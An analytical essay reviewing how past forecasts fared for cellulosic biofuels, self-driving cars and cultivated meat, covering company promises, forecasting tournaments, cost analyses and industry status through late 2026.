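KiOR's business depended on getting more than 60 gallons of fuel from each dry ton of wood. When it sold shares to the public in 2011, it put its yield at 67 gallons, with a target of up to 90 at commercial scale. It promised a cost of $1.80 per gallon. But most early tests had given yields in the low 20s, and in late 2008 its science director had reported that none exceeded 30. If wood costs $60 a ton, the wood in each gallon costs $0.90 at a yield of 67 gallons and $2.40 at a yield of 25. The higher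 figure exceeds the whole promised cost, even before counting the plant, the workers or the catalyst. The catalyst cost $6,000 to $8,000 a ton, while KiOR's plan depended on a price in the low thousands.

KiOR still built its plant in Columbus, Mississippi, which had a capacity of 13 million gallons a year and shipped its first fuel in 2013. All US producers of cellulosic fuel together earned credits for only about 0.8 million gallons that year, so KiOR must have sold less than a tenth of its capacity. It stopped production at the plant in January 2014 and filed for bankruptcy that November. Mohorčich reports that yields never reached 60 gallons.

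It is hard to say whether better management would have saved KiOR. In 2008 its chief technology officer, Paul O'Connor, blocked baseline tests that would have let researchers see which changes helped. In 2010 managers kept the head of plant testing out of the design of the demonstration unit, and they later had to replace the unit's main reactor. O'Connor eventually blamed bad choices rather than the technology. Mohorčich blames both, which seems right, though there is little evidence that any version of the process could have worked. Several groups inside the company tried alternatives, and none succeeded in time.

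Range Fuels had failed earlier and more completely. It broke ground on a gasification plant in Soperton, Georgia, in November 2007. The first phase was to make 20 million gallons of ethanol a year from wood, and the company planned to reach 100 million eventually. It won a federal grant of up to $76 million and a federal guarantee for an $80 million loan. In 2010 the plant produced some methanol, a simpler alcohol, and then a small batch of ethanol. The company closed it in January 2011, and a year later another firm bought the site for about $5 million.

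Amyris used sugarcane syrup instead of cellulose. It engineered yeast to turn the syrup into farnesene, an oil that can be made into diesel. It told investors it would produce 40 to 50 million liters in 2012, but withdrew the forecast in February of that year. It then moved into cosmetics ingredients, which sell in small volumes at high prices, and Mohorčich credits that change for its survival. That was reasonable in 2019, but Amyris filed for bankruptcy in August 2023. Going from a laboratory to a full-size plant was difficult even with sugarcane syrup, which is easier to process than stalks and wood.

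The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla backed all three firms, so they are not independent cases. According to a senior scientist at KiOR, Khosla and a partner made the important decisions there. The other two firms in the history took fewer risks. Renewable Energy Group made biodiesel by established methods and became the largest US producer. Novozymes sold enzymes to fuel makers and left others to build the fuel plants.

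### What caused the shortfall

The first failures came before oil prices fell, so the fall in prices, though a popular explanation, doesn't account for them. Crude oil averaged over $100 a barrel from 2011 to 2013 and was still above $100 when KiOR stopped its plant. Prices collapsed only in the second half of 2014.

The law partly protected the next group of plants from the collapse in oil prices. Abengoa and a joint venture of POET and DSM opened plants in 2014, and DuPont opened one in 2015. Together they could in theory make about 80 million gallons of cellulosic ethanol a year from stalks and other crop waste. When the EPA lowers the cellulosic requirement, it must sell refiners waiver credits at $3.00 minus the wholesale price of gasoline, adjusted for inflation, with a minimum of 25 cents. With gasoline at $1.50, and leaving inflation aside, a credit costs $1.50, so a refiner should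 be willing to pay about $3.00 for a gallon of cellulosic ethanol.

All three plants closed anyway. Abengoa's parent company ran out of money, and DuPont left the business in 2017. POET and DSM had trouble with the first step, in which heat and acid open up the stalks. They stopped commercial production in 2019, and POET blamed the EPA for excusing too many refineries from their obligations.

The 2008 financial crisis made loans scarce just as companies needed hundreds of millions of dollars for their first plants. That could explain a delay of two or three years, but hardly a shortfall of more than 99% in liquid fuel by 2022. The crisis also hit corn ethanol. VeraSun, one of the largest producers, went bankrupt in October 2008, but the oil refiner Valero bought several of its plants and kept making ethanol in them. The buyer of Range Fuels' site, by contrast, got little more than land and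 equipment.

The EPA's waivers were mostly a result of the shortfall, since the agency lowered the requirement to what it thought producers could make. The waivers may still have discouraged later investment. The EPA also issued its rules for 2014 and 2015 very late, which left investors unsure of the requirements. Demand was limited too, because corn ethanol already filled most of the 10% of ordinary gasoline that could be ethanol. Billions of gallons of cellulosic ethanol would have needed different pumps and, for the strongest blends, different cars. The industry never produced enough for this to matter, and the limit would not have applied to KiOR's gasoline and diesel.

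The growth of biogas is the best evidence that technology was the main cause of the shortfall. Biogas qualified for the same credits under the same waivers, and its output grew roughly twentyfold between 2014 and 2022. Landfill operators already knew how to capture and clean the gas. The subsidy was evidently large enough to expand a process that worked, but it couldn't make an unreliable process reliable by a legal deadline. The comparison is imperfect because a gas project is smaller and easier to finance than a cellulosic refinery.

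### The forecast for 2031

Total biofuel use is growing, and recent official forecasts of it have been somewhat low. In December 2021 the IEA forecast that the world would use 186 billion liters in 2026, Argus (2021) reported. *IEA predicts growth in global biofuel supply through 2026* (Krueger 2022) gives a similar IEA forecast of 3.3 million barrels a day, or about 190 billion liters a year. Figures in the IEA's *Renewable transport*, from the 2025 edition of its renewables report, imply that the world was already using somewhat under 200 billion liters in 2024. Use therefore reached the forecast level about two years early, a small error compared with those in forecasts for cellulosic fuel.

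In November 2026 the IEA raised its biofuel forecast by 40% from the previous year's, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA forecasts almost 4,800 GW of renewable capacity additions through 2031* (2026). The 40% almost certainly refers to growth rather than total use. The 2025 edition implied biofuel use of about 6.5 exajoules in 2030 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), and 40% more would be 9.1. That is more than the just under 9 exajoules that Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Raises Liquid Biofuels Growth Outlook through 2031* gives for all renewable energy in transport in 2031, including the electricity for cars. If the IEA raised growth by 40%, from roughly 1.2 exajoules to 1.7, total use around 2030 would be only about 7% higher than it forecast before. Similarly, in the previous year's revision the IEA raised growth by 50% and the 2030 total by 10%.

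New policy is the main reason for the increase. War in Iran and the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz disrupted oil supplies in 2026, and governments responded to shortages and high pump prices by requiring more biofuel in gasoline and diesel. EcoPortal's *La AIE sostiene que la seguridad energética impulsa la expansión de fuentes* (2026) reports that most of these governments were in Southeast Asia and Latin America. A forecaster in 2025 who assumed that policies would stay the same would have missed the increase, just as the IEA's solar scenarios missed later subsidies.

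Most of the fuels involved are old ones. Even before the crisis, the IEA expected Brazil, Indonesia and India to provide about three-quarters of the growth in biofuels for road transport. Brazil has many cars that can run on high ethanol blends. Indonesia required diesel to contain 40% biodiesel in 2025 and subsidizes the difference in price. India's yearly ethanol use has risen from less than 2 billion liters in 2018 to more than 11 billion, according to the IEA's *India’s bioenergy sector set for strong growth, driven by effective policy support*.

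Biofuels International's *Global biofuel demand to grow by nearly 70% as food prices rise* reports a much higher forecast from Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns against crop-based fuels. The group warned in June 2026 that world consumption could rise by 70% by 2030, compared with about 30% in the IEA's revised forecast. Mandates can also weaken. In the United States, biodiesel output fell by 40% between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, when the credits had lost much of their value and producers were unsure about tax rules. The EPA has exempted refiners from 770 million credits' worth of their 2025 obligations and now proposes to reassign that amount, according to Biofuels International's *ACE urges EPA to swiftly reallocate 2025 waived gallons*.

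Cellulosic ethanol contributes almost nothing to these numbers. In 2025 the IEA still listed it among emerging technologies that might matter mostly after 2030. Shagun reports in *Food crops to remain backbone of global biofuel production through 2035* that the OECD and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, in their yearly agricultural outlook, expect corn, sugarcane and vegetable oils to dominate until 2035, with limited growth in cellulosic fuel.

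## Self-driving cars: launch dates that were missed

Developers of self-driving cars had a product that looked finished long before they could sell it, whereas the makers of cellulosic fuel never had a reliable process. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the pedals. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype with no steering wheel. Over the next few years carmakers, start-ups and analysts published launch dates, most of them around 2020.

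### The promises and what happened

SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts cars into six levels of automation. Levels 0 and 1 cover cars with little or no automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as a highway traffic jam, and the driver can look away but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi that carries passengers with no human driver in the vehicle, needs no driver within a set area and set conditions. A Level 5 car would need no driver anywhere, but nobody sells one.

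The table lists prominent claims by the occasion on which each was first made.

| Source of the claim | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson of Google, TED talk, March 2015 | His team would make sure his 11-year-old son never needed a driver's license | about 2019 | Driverless rides only for invited people near Phoenix |
| BI Intelligence, report, 2015 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | At most a few hundred without a driver |
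| IHS Automotive, press release, June 2016 | Nearly 600,000 autonomous cars sold a year | 2025 | A few thousand, mostly for taxi fleets |
| BMW with Intel and Mobileye, press conference, July 2016 | Highly and fully automated cars in series production | 2021 | First Level 3 option in 2024 |
| Mark Fields of Ford, press conference, August 2016 | Level 4 taxis in high volume | 2021 | None; Ford closed its developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
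| John Zimmer of Lyft, online essay, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Almost none |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, press call, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | end of 2017 | No such trip by then |
| Honda, press briefing, June 2017 | A car that drives itself on highways | 2020 | Level 3 car in March 2021; 100 made |
| General Motors, investor event, November 2017 | Large robotaxi fleets in dense cities | 2019 | Public rides from 2022; GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
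| Waymo (Google's former project) with Jaguar, launch event, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar robotaxis, enough for a million trips a day | about 2022 | 1,500 in May 2025 |
| Musk, investor event, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None; first public rides in June 2025 |

Honda came closest to meeting its deadline, which it set at a 2017 briefing. Japan's transport ministry approved its Level 3 system in November 2020, and Honda began leasing the car about two months late. The system worked only in slow expressway traffic. Honda also said at the briefing that it would have the technology for a Level 4 private car by about 2025, and it still doesn't sell one.

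BI Intelligence, a research service of Business Insider, was right by its own definition, which counted any car that could steer, accelerate and brake with limited or no help from the driver. That includes Level 2 cars, and the world probably had well over 10 million cars that met the definition by 2020. But most readers of the headline probably pictured cars without drivers, and the number was tens of thousands of times too high for those.

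Many of these claims were closer to targets or sales pitches than to forecasts. GM gave its date to investors, and Tesla raised more than $2 billion in the month after Musk promised a million robotaxis. Independent analysts had less to gain, but some made even bolder claims, including the think tank RethinkX in its 2017 transport forecast.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks tracks twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). Brooks chose which predictions to include, so the list can't give a base rate for such promises. Still, unbiased forecasters would be very unlikely to have been late all eighteen times.

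### Why a good demonstration was weak evidence

A self-driving service drives millions of miles, so it will meet problems that a demonstration of a few miles will probably miss. Suppose a car meets a situation it can't handle once every 10,000 miles on average. A 20-mile demonstration would then avoid any such situation 99.8% of the time. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At the same failure rate, they would have met about 36 such situations a day.

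Companies can also choose the route for a demonstration. In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself, with a caption claiming that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The head of Tesla's Autopilot software testified in 2022 that the team had mapped the route in advance and that drivers had taken over during test runs.

Some rare situations also affect a whole fleet at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Testing a single car would not have revealed this problem.

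Proving safety takes even more miles. In the mid-2010s, Americans died in crashes at a rate r of about 1.1 per 100 million miles driven. The chance that a car with that death rate would drive M miles without a death is e^(−rM). This chance falls below 5% once M exceeds ln(20)/r, or about 270 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in 2016, when no company had driven a tenth of that distance. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo has now driven more than 200 million miles.

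Minor crashes are more common than serious ones, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo says its cars crash far less often than human drivers do (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In California, it reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, counting even the slightest contact. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable figures.

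Each new city also takes time. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo planned to begin there by mapping streets and running tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. In Dallas, Waymo opened to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone in August. Its *From the road* (2026) describes driverless freeway tests in Dallas as still to come. A forecaster who assumed the software would spread everywhere at once, like a phone app, would have missed years of this work.

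Waymo has remote staff who can tell a stuck car what to do, and it pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that robotaxis were believed to need remote help every few miles. California's figures suggest they need it much less often, with 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter, or one every 206 miles. The two figures may not be comparable, since a worker could advise a car that hasn't stopped. Even at the lower rate, cars need help on about 4 of every 100 rides, and the company has to pay for it.

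Regulation caused some delay, but probably less than companies suggested. California didn't accept applications for tests without a driver until April 2018, and Congress never passed a bill to let each manufacturer put up to 100,000 cars without human controls on the road every year. But Arizona had few restrictions, and even there Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, five years after Mahan's ride.

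Cost also mattered. Early test cars carried a laser scanner that cost about $75,000. Waymo said in 2017 that it had cut this by 90%, but a robotaxi's earnings still have to cover cleaning, charging, repairs and remote staff. When promoters compared a robotaxi with an ordinary taxi, they tended to subtract the driver's wages without adding the wages of the workers who keep the robotaxi running.

### The Wharton and Good Judgment challenge

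People with nothing to sell made somewhat better forecasts, at least over short periods. In *Good Judgment "Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations" Challenge*, Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde report on a public forecasting tournament that the Wharton School ran with Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Between July 2017 and August 2018, nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions, nine about electric cars and eight about self-driving cars.

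| Self-driving question | Crowd's early view | Crowd's view near the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Uber settle or lose Waymo's trade-secrets case by July 2018? | 75% yes | 75% yes | Yes |
| Will a US law allow more exemptions from vehicle rules by January 2018? | 30% yes | near 0% | No |
| How many copies will developers make of Baidu's driving software by March 30, 2018? | split among three ranges | 2,001–3,000 | 2,001–3,000 |
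| Will Waymo launch a public driverless service by July 2018? | 75% yes | 15% yes | Yes |
| Will GM test a car in New York City by April 2018? | 70% yes | near 0% | No |
| How many accident reports will California receive in the first half of 2018? | fewer than 10 | 20–29 | 26 |
| Will Audi sell a car with its Level 3 system by July 20, 2018? | near 0% | near 0% | No |
| How many firms will hold California permits for driverless tests on July 1, 2018? | 1–3 | zero | zero |

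Of the 17 questions, the crowd was right from the start on five, moved sharply to the right answer on five, moved there gradually on five, and was still wrong at the end on two. This record partly reflects timing, because such questions get much easier as their deadlines approach. If GM hasn't started testing in New York by late March, anyone can see that it will miss an April 1 deadline.

The early forecasts are a better guide to how people thought about the industry, and they were too optimistic. On six of the eight self-driving questions, the crowd leaned optimistic during the first half of the time the question was open. It initially gave GM a 70% chance of starting tests that the company had announced only weeks before. It was much more skeptical of Audi, which had presented its Level 3 system in 2017 and abandoned it in 2020.

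Kapoor and colleagues give no overall Brier score for the crowd. The ten best forecasters did clearly better than the rest, scoring between 0.13 and 0.36 against medians of 0.34 to 0.43. Three of the ten had also made the top ten in the previous year's tournament, which is some evidence of skill rather than luck.

One of the two final errors was the question about Waymo. The crowd's 15% gives a Brier score of 0.72 on the scale from 0 to 1, much worse than a coin flip. But the rules counted a service for invited riders, and they allowed an employee in the car as long as that person wasn't in the driver's seat. By the ordinary meaning of "open to the public", the answer would have been no, and the crowd's forecast would have been good. (The other error had a similar cause. Forecasters relied on a website that estimated how many Model 3 cars Tesla had produced, while the question asked how many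 it had delivered.)

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks published his predictions on January 1, 2018, and has promised to score them every January until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. Many readers in 2018 found them very pessimistic.

Brooks was right that robotaxis would not reach ten major US cities before 2025. Waymo was in five at the end of 2025. He also predicted that they would not reach 50 of the 100 largest cities before 2028. In his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he already counts this as correct, because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to 50 in 2027 alone. He now also includes cars that get remote help, which makes it harder for his prediction to come true.

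His clearest error was a forecast that proved eight years too pessimistic. He expected that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked in part of a major city before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He hesitates to call the prediction wrong because people help the cars remotely, which he argues falls short of Level 4. But the SAE's definition allows remote advice as long as the car does the driving, so it seems fairer to count the prediction as a miss.

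Predictions of the form "no earlier than" also have a built-in advantage, because they come out right if the event is late or never happens. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5%. He scores the prediction as correct, although he admits that the date was probably "wildly optimistic". Only one of his predictions about cars has a latest date as well as an earliest one. He predicted that a city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and he now thinks this prediction is in grave danger of being wrong.

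Brooks's newer judgments of Tesla already look wrong. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was not on a path to a real robotaxi service, and that its planned taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. By December that taxi, the Cybercab, was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. But weekly rides had fallen from about 330,000 in April to about 288,000 in July and August, probably in part because Waymo stopped using freeways in May. Weekly rides in September were only 8% above their April level.

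In the third quarter, Waymo earned nothing on 47.9% of its miles in California because no rider was aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was using cars to prepare new areas. Waymo doesn't publish its own profits. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports Waymo's results in a division with several other businesses. That division lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

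Waymo aims to give one million rides a week across all its cities by the end of 2026, up from more than 400,000 in February. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of about 3,600 cars in 13 metropolitan areas, with roughly 2,100 in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, Waymo gave about 600,000 rides a week in September. It would then have needed to grow by nearly two-thirds in three months to reach its target.

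A new restriction has made that harder. In early November, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone, and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California had found similar incidents in May. On November 11, it banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

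Waymo has a mixed record on its short-term promises. It opened in both cities it had promised for 2025 and all five it had named for 2026. But in February 2026 it said new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities that year. It operated in six metropolitan areas at the time and in 13 in September.

Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller than Waymo's but growing fast. It started in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring from the front passenger seat. That October Musk said the fleet there would reach 500 cars by the end of the year, but a month later he expected about 60. By November 2026 Tesla was offering rides with no employee in the car in seven cities in Texas and Florida (IT之家, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*, 2026). The distance its cars had driven without a monitor rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by September 3 (James, *Tesla Robotaxi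 fleet hits one million*, 2026). In one week in October Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin, but nationally Waymo still drove seven times as many as Tesla (Lambert, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, 2026). In December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles without saying whether that included miles with a monitor.

Chinese companies have reached a similar stage. Baidu told investors in November 2025 that its Apollo Go service had passed 250,000 driverless rides in a week. Pony.ai had just under a thousand robotaxis at the time and aimed to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. Baidu also missed a date, having planned in 2016 to mass-produce self-driving cars within five years.

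### Date, scale and end point

The narrow forecast that people in some American city would be able to hail a driverless taxi was wrong mostly about timing, and not by much. GM gave a date of 2019 and Ford gave 2021. Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and throughout San Francisco in 2024. It would also have been wrong to conclude from the failures at Ford and GM that the technology would never work.

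The errors in scale were far larger. Musk forecast a million robotaxis for 2020, about 280 times Waymo's whole fleet in September 2026. In 2018 Waymo planned for cars that could make a million trips a day. Its present target of a million a week would be a seventh of that, more than four years late. The arrival of a working car began a slow expansion in which every city needed its own testing, depots and staff. These forecasters had expected mass use to start as soon as a working car arrived.

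Some forecasts were also wrong about how self-driving cars would be used, at least so far. Zimmer predicted in his essay that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. BMW, Honda and Tesla expected to sell self-driving cars to individuals, and Musk thought owners would rent theirs out as taxis. Instead, passengers today can take rides in company-owned fleets that operate within mapped areas, with people on call to help. These services compete much more with Uber and regular taxis than with private cars.

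Even in California, its largest market, Waymo accounted for only about 0.04% of the miles driven in the third quarter, including those without passengers. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year. If Waymo's mileage grew by 50% a year and total driving stayed the same, its share would reach 1% in about eight years.

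## Cultivated and plant-based meat: early dates and large market forecasts

Robotaxis began carrying paying passengers a few years late, but the largest fleets are now growing quickly. Cultivated meat also went on sale later than its developers had promised, and six years after the first sale only a few companies sell it regularly. Cost is still the main obstacle. Plant-based meat, made from soy, pea or wheat protein, has been easy to produce for decades. By 2019 supermarkets and burger chains were selling versions aimed at meat eaters, but forecasters mostly overestimated how much people would keep buying.

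### Dates for cultivated meat

Dullaghan (2021), in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, collected 273 public predictions for the think tank Rethink Priorities. He started with 186 that the magazine *Mother Jones* had compiled, mostly from companies and a handful of researchers. He added 11 from Animal Charity Evaluators and 76 he had come across in his own research.

By January 2022, 90 of the predictions about cultivated meat reaching the market could be checked. Ten were right, and the other 80 had all expected more cultivated meat on sale than there was. Almost none of the predictions made more than seven years ahead were right.

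Even ten correct predictions is a generous count, because most of them depend on a single event. In December 2020, a private club in Singapore began selling chicken nuggets made by the Californian company Eat Just, which were about 70% cultivated meat. By October 2021 the club had stopped offering them, at least for a while. Dullaghan lists nine of the correct predictions. Three said only that a product was at least some number of years away, and one came from Eat Just in the week of the sale. Another promised "commercially viable" meat, which the nuggets arguably weren't, because Eat Just sold them at a loss. That leaves four clear successes, with horizons of two to five years.

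The wording of a prediction could decide its score. The collection includes two statements by the Israeli company Aleph Farms from December 2018. The prediction that its steak would not be available for at least two years counted as right, while the prediction that it would be ready to sell within two years counted as wrong. Aleph did not win approval in Singapore until August 2026, and it plans to reach restaurants there in 2027 (Chakraborty, 2026, *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval*).

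| Source of the prediction | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Post of Mosa Meat, February 2017 | Price acceptable to the broader public | 2023–2025 | Not reached |
| SuperMeat, January 2018 | On supermarket shelves | about 2021 | Not by the end of 2025 |
| Eat Just, February 2018 | First product on sale | end of 2018 | Singapore, December 2020 |
| Memphis Meats (now Upside Foods), March 2018 | In high-end restaurants | 2019 | July 2023 |
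| Memphis Meats, March 2018 | Cost of $3 to $4 per pound | 2021 | Not reached |
| Aleph Farms, December 2018 | Steak ready to sell | 2020 | Approved in Singapore, August 2026 |

The pandemic may have delayed some launches, but it can't explain the deadlines that companies missed in 2018 and 2019.

Dullaghan did not search systematically, and he warns that the predictions are probably not representative. Few included probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Company founders also had a reason to be optimistic, because they needed to attract investors. The researcher Anders Sandberg suggested that pessimists tend not to publish dates, because they think a technology is impossible or its timing too uncertain. The collection could therefore lean optimistic even if specialists as a whole did not. It still gives a reasonable picture of what an investor or newspaper reader would have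 seen, and predictions of "in a few years" were wrong about nine times out of ten.

### Predictions due by 2026

In 2021, another 113 predictions about market arrival were still open, most of them about particular companies or meat other than chicken. Only 18 looked more than five years ahead, so the deadlines for most have now passed. A full rescoring would require checking each one, but few can have come true because few companies have anything to sell.

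The Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to animal products, counts 142 companies that specialize in cultivated meat and seafood. According to its *2026 State of the Industry report*, seven companies had clearance to sell a product when the report appeared in April. Only three had steady sales in 2025: Wildtype (salmon), Good Meat (Eat Just's chicken business) and the Australian company Vow (quail). A prediction that some company would sell cultivated fish by 2026 was therefore right, but most predictions that a particular company would be selling by then must have been wrong.

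The 28 predictions that cultivated meat would match the price of ordinary meat have done worse. Three were for 2021 or earlier and failed, and most of the others gave dates between 2024 and 2031. No company has yet reached that price in shops. Good Meat began selling a product in a Singapore butcher's shop in 2024, but only 3% of it was cultivated chicken.

More approvals came in late 2026. Upside Foods won its second US clearance and began selling a new chicken product in California, according to Framtiden's *UPSIDE Foodsが米国で2度目の認可を得て培養鶏肉を発売、レストランや食堂での提供がスタート* (2026). In Britain, Ivy Farm has approval to supply cultivated beef for pet food, BusinessGreen's *Lab-grown Wagyu gets tails wagging with regulatory approval for UK pet food* (2026) reports.

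Florida banned the sale of cultivated meat in 2024, and a federal appeals court has upheld the ban (Protein Report, *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge*, 2026). By September 2025, seven states with about a fifth of the US population had passed permanent or temporary bans. These laws will probably reduce future sales, but they came too late to explain most of the missed dates in Dullaghan's collection.

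Funding has also fallen. Cultivated meat companies raised $73.9 million in 2025, down from $139 million in 2024 and more than $1 billion in 2021. Believer Meats, which had just finished a large factory in North Carolina, closed at the end of 2025, as AgFunder reported in *Crunch time for cultivated meat as Believer Meats calls its quits*.

### How engineers estimated the cost

Companies usually announced a price or a date without showing how they would reach it. Engineers instead produced techno-economic analyses, which are scenarios rather than forecasts. They designed a factory on paper, calculated how much meat its vessels could make, and divided the total cost of equipment, ingredients, energy and labor by that output.

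Three of these studies dominated the debate, and their estimates of the cost per kilogram varied widely. Risner and colleagues (2020) estimated about $437,000 with the methods and prices of the time, and about $2 if researchers solved every major technical problem. The Dutch consultancy CE Delft (2021) estimated between about $6 and about $22,400. David Humbird (2020), a chemical engineer, estimated more than $200 with unmodified animal cells and about $37 for a large plant using improved cells.

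Most of that spread comes from the assumptions. The highest figures are based on laboratory prices for ingredients, and the lowest on the assumption that several future breakthroughs will happen. A promoter could quote $2 or $6 accurately and still mislead people by leaving out these assumptions. Humbird focused on which breakthroughs physics and biology would allow, so his best case was the most expensive of the three.

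**Cell density** is the share of a vessel's contents that is cells. A higher density yields more meat per batch from the same equipment. But cells give off waste that slows their growth, and a thick mixture makes it hard to get enough oxygen to all of them. In Humbird's analysis, cells can fill at most about 25% of a large vessel, or roughly 5 tons in a 20,000-liter vessel. Future Meat (later Believer Meats) claimed a density of 36%, but in an 800-liter facility, where mixing is easier.

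**The growth medium** is the liquid that feeds the cells. It contains sugar, salts, amino acids and growth factors, the proteins that tell cells to divide. If a liter of medium yields 50 grams of meat, a kilogram takes 20 liters, which would cost $2,000 at $100 a liter or $4 at $0.20 a liter. Much of the disagreement was about how pure the ingredients had to be. One supplier's feed-grade lysine, an amino acid, cost €3 per kilogram, against €227 for the pharmaceutical grade. Companies expected to use the feed grade, but Humbird doubted that cells would grow well enough on it.

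**Vessel size** matters because a few big vessels usually cost less per liter than many small ones. When these studies came out, companies were using vessels of about 1,000 to 10,000 liters and needed ones that held tens of thousands of liters. Big vessels are difficult to keep sterile. Animal cells divide about once a day and some bacteria every half hour, so a few stray bacteria can ruin a whole batch. Humbird assumed the vessels would be kept in pharmaceutical cleanrooms, which are very expensive, but Mosa Meat argued that a sealed vessel could operate in an ordinary food factory.

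The companies have since made progress on two of the three. Several announced medium costs of $0.20 a liter or less in 2025, and Vow now runs a 20,000-liter vessel in Sydney, according to the Good Food Institute. Humbird was probably too pessimistic about ingredients. But even with cheap medium, the meat will be expensive if the cells grow poorly or the factory costs too much, and the institute says reliable figures for equipment and facility costs are lacking.

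Some observers again expect low prices soon. Bambridge-Sutton (2026), in *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?*, reports that the consultancy Arthur D. Little thinks cultivated meat is getting closer to the price of ordinary meat. Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, recalls sharing a single nugget in 2016 that he guesses cost about $15,000. In 2025 more than 60 guests at a Washington restaurant ate a five-course meal built around cultivated meatballs and salmon. Friedrich founded the Good Food Institute, so he isn't neutral, but he made one of the four clearly correct predictions in Dullaghan's collection. The fall in cost he describes is real, but even after a 99% fall from that starting price, a nugget would cost about $150, far too much for an ordinary buyer.

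### The Rethink Priorities panel and its critics

Dullaghan and his colleague Linch Zhang also commissioned new forecasts, this time with probabilities, for Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*. In late 2021, they paid six people to spend 15 hours each forecasting. Five were highly ranked on the forecasting website Metaculus, and the sixth was a cultivated meat scientist. The forecasters could not see each other's answers. They counted a product if more than 51% of its meat came from animal cells, and they had to assume that no transformative AI would arrive first.

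The table gives the panel's probabilities that annual sales would exceed each level by the end of the year shown.

| Metric tons sold in a year | By 2031 | By 2036 | By 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| More than 1 million | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| More than 10 million | not asked | 3% | 18% |
| More than 50 million | not asked | not asked | 9% |

The lowest level, 100,000 tons, is about 0.02% of the roughly 545 million tons of meat and seafood the world produces each year. It is close to US production of plant-based meat in 2020. The panel gave a 15% probability of reaching this level by 2031, but only 6% if the meat also had to sell for less than $10 per kilogram wholesale.

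Consultancies had been far more optimistic. In 2021 McKinsey projected sales of 400,000 to 2.1 million tons in 2030, worth $5 billion to $25 billion. Kearney expected cultivated meat to take 10% of the world's meat market in 2030 and 35% in 2040. In 2019 RethinkX predicted that demand for cattle products would fall by 70% by 2030. Rethink Priorities points out that McKinsey and Kearney did not publish the calculations behind their growth rates, and that both assumed cheap amino acids.

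Much of the panel's disagreement was about which older industry was the best comparison. Optimists pointed to solar panels and genome sequencing, where costs had fallen sharply, while pessimists pointed to biofuels and genetically modified crops. One forecaster noted that even solar had not grown as fast as a rise from 100,000 tons around 2028 to 10 million in 2036 would require. Another gave production a 92% chance of passing 100,000 tons by 2051, unless the technology proved as hard as nuclear fusion. On average, the highest and lowest answers to the production questions were 48 percentage points apart.

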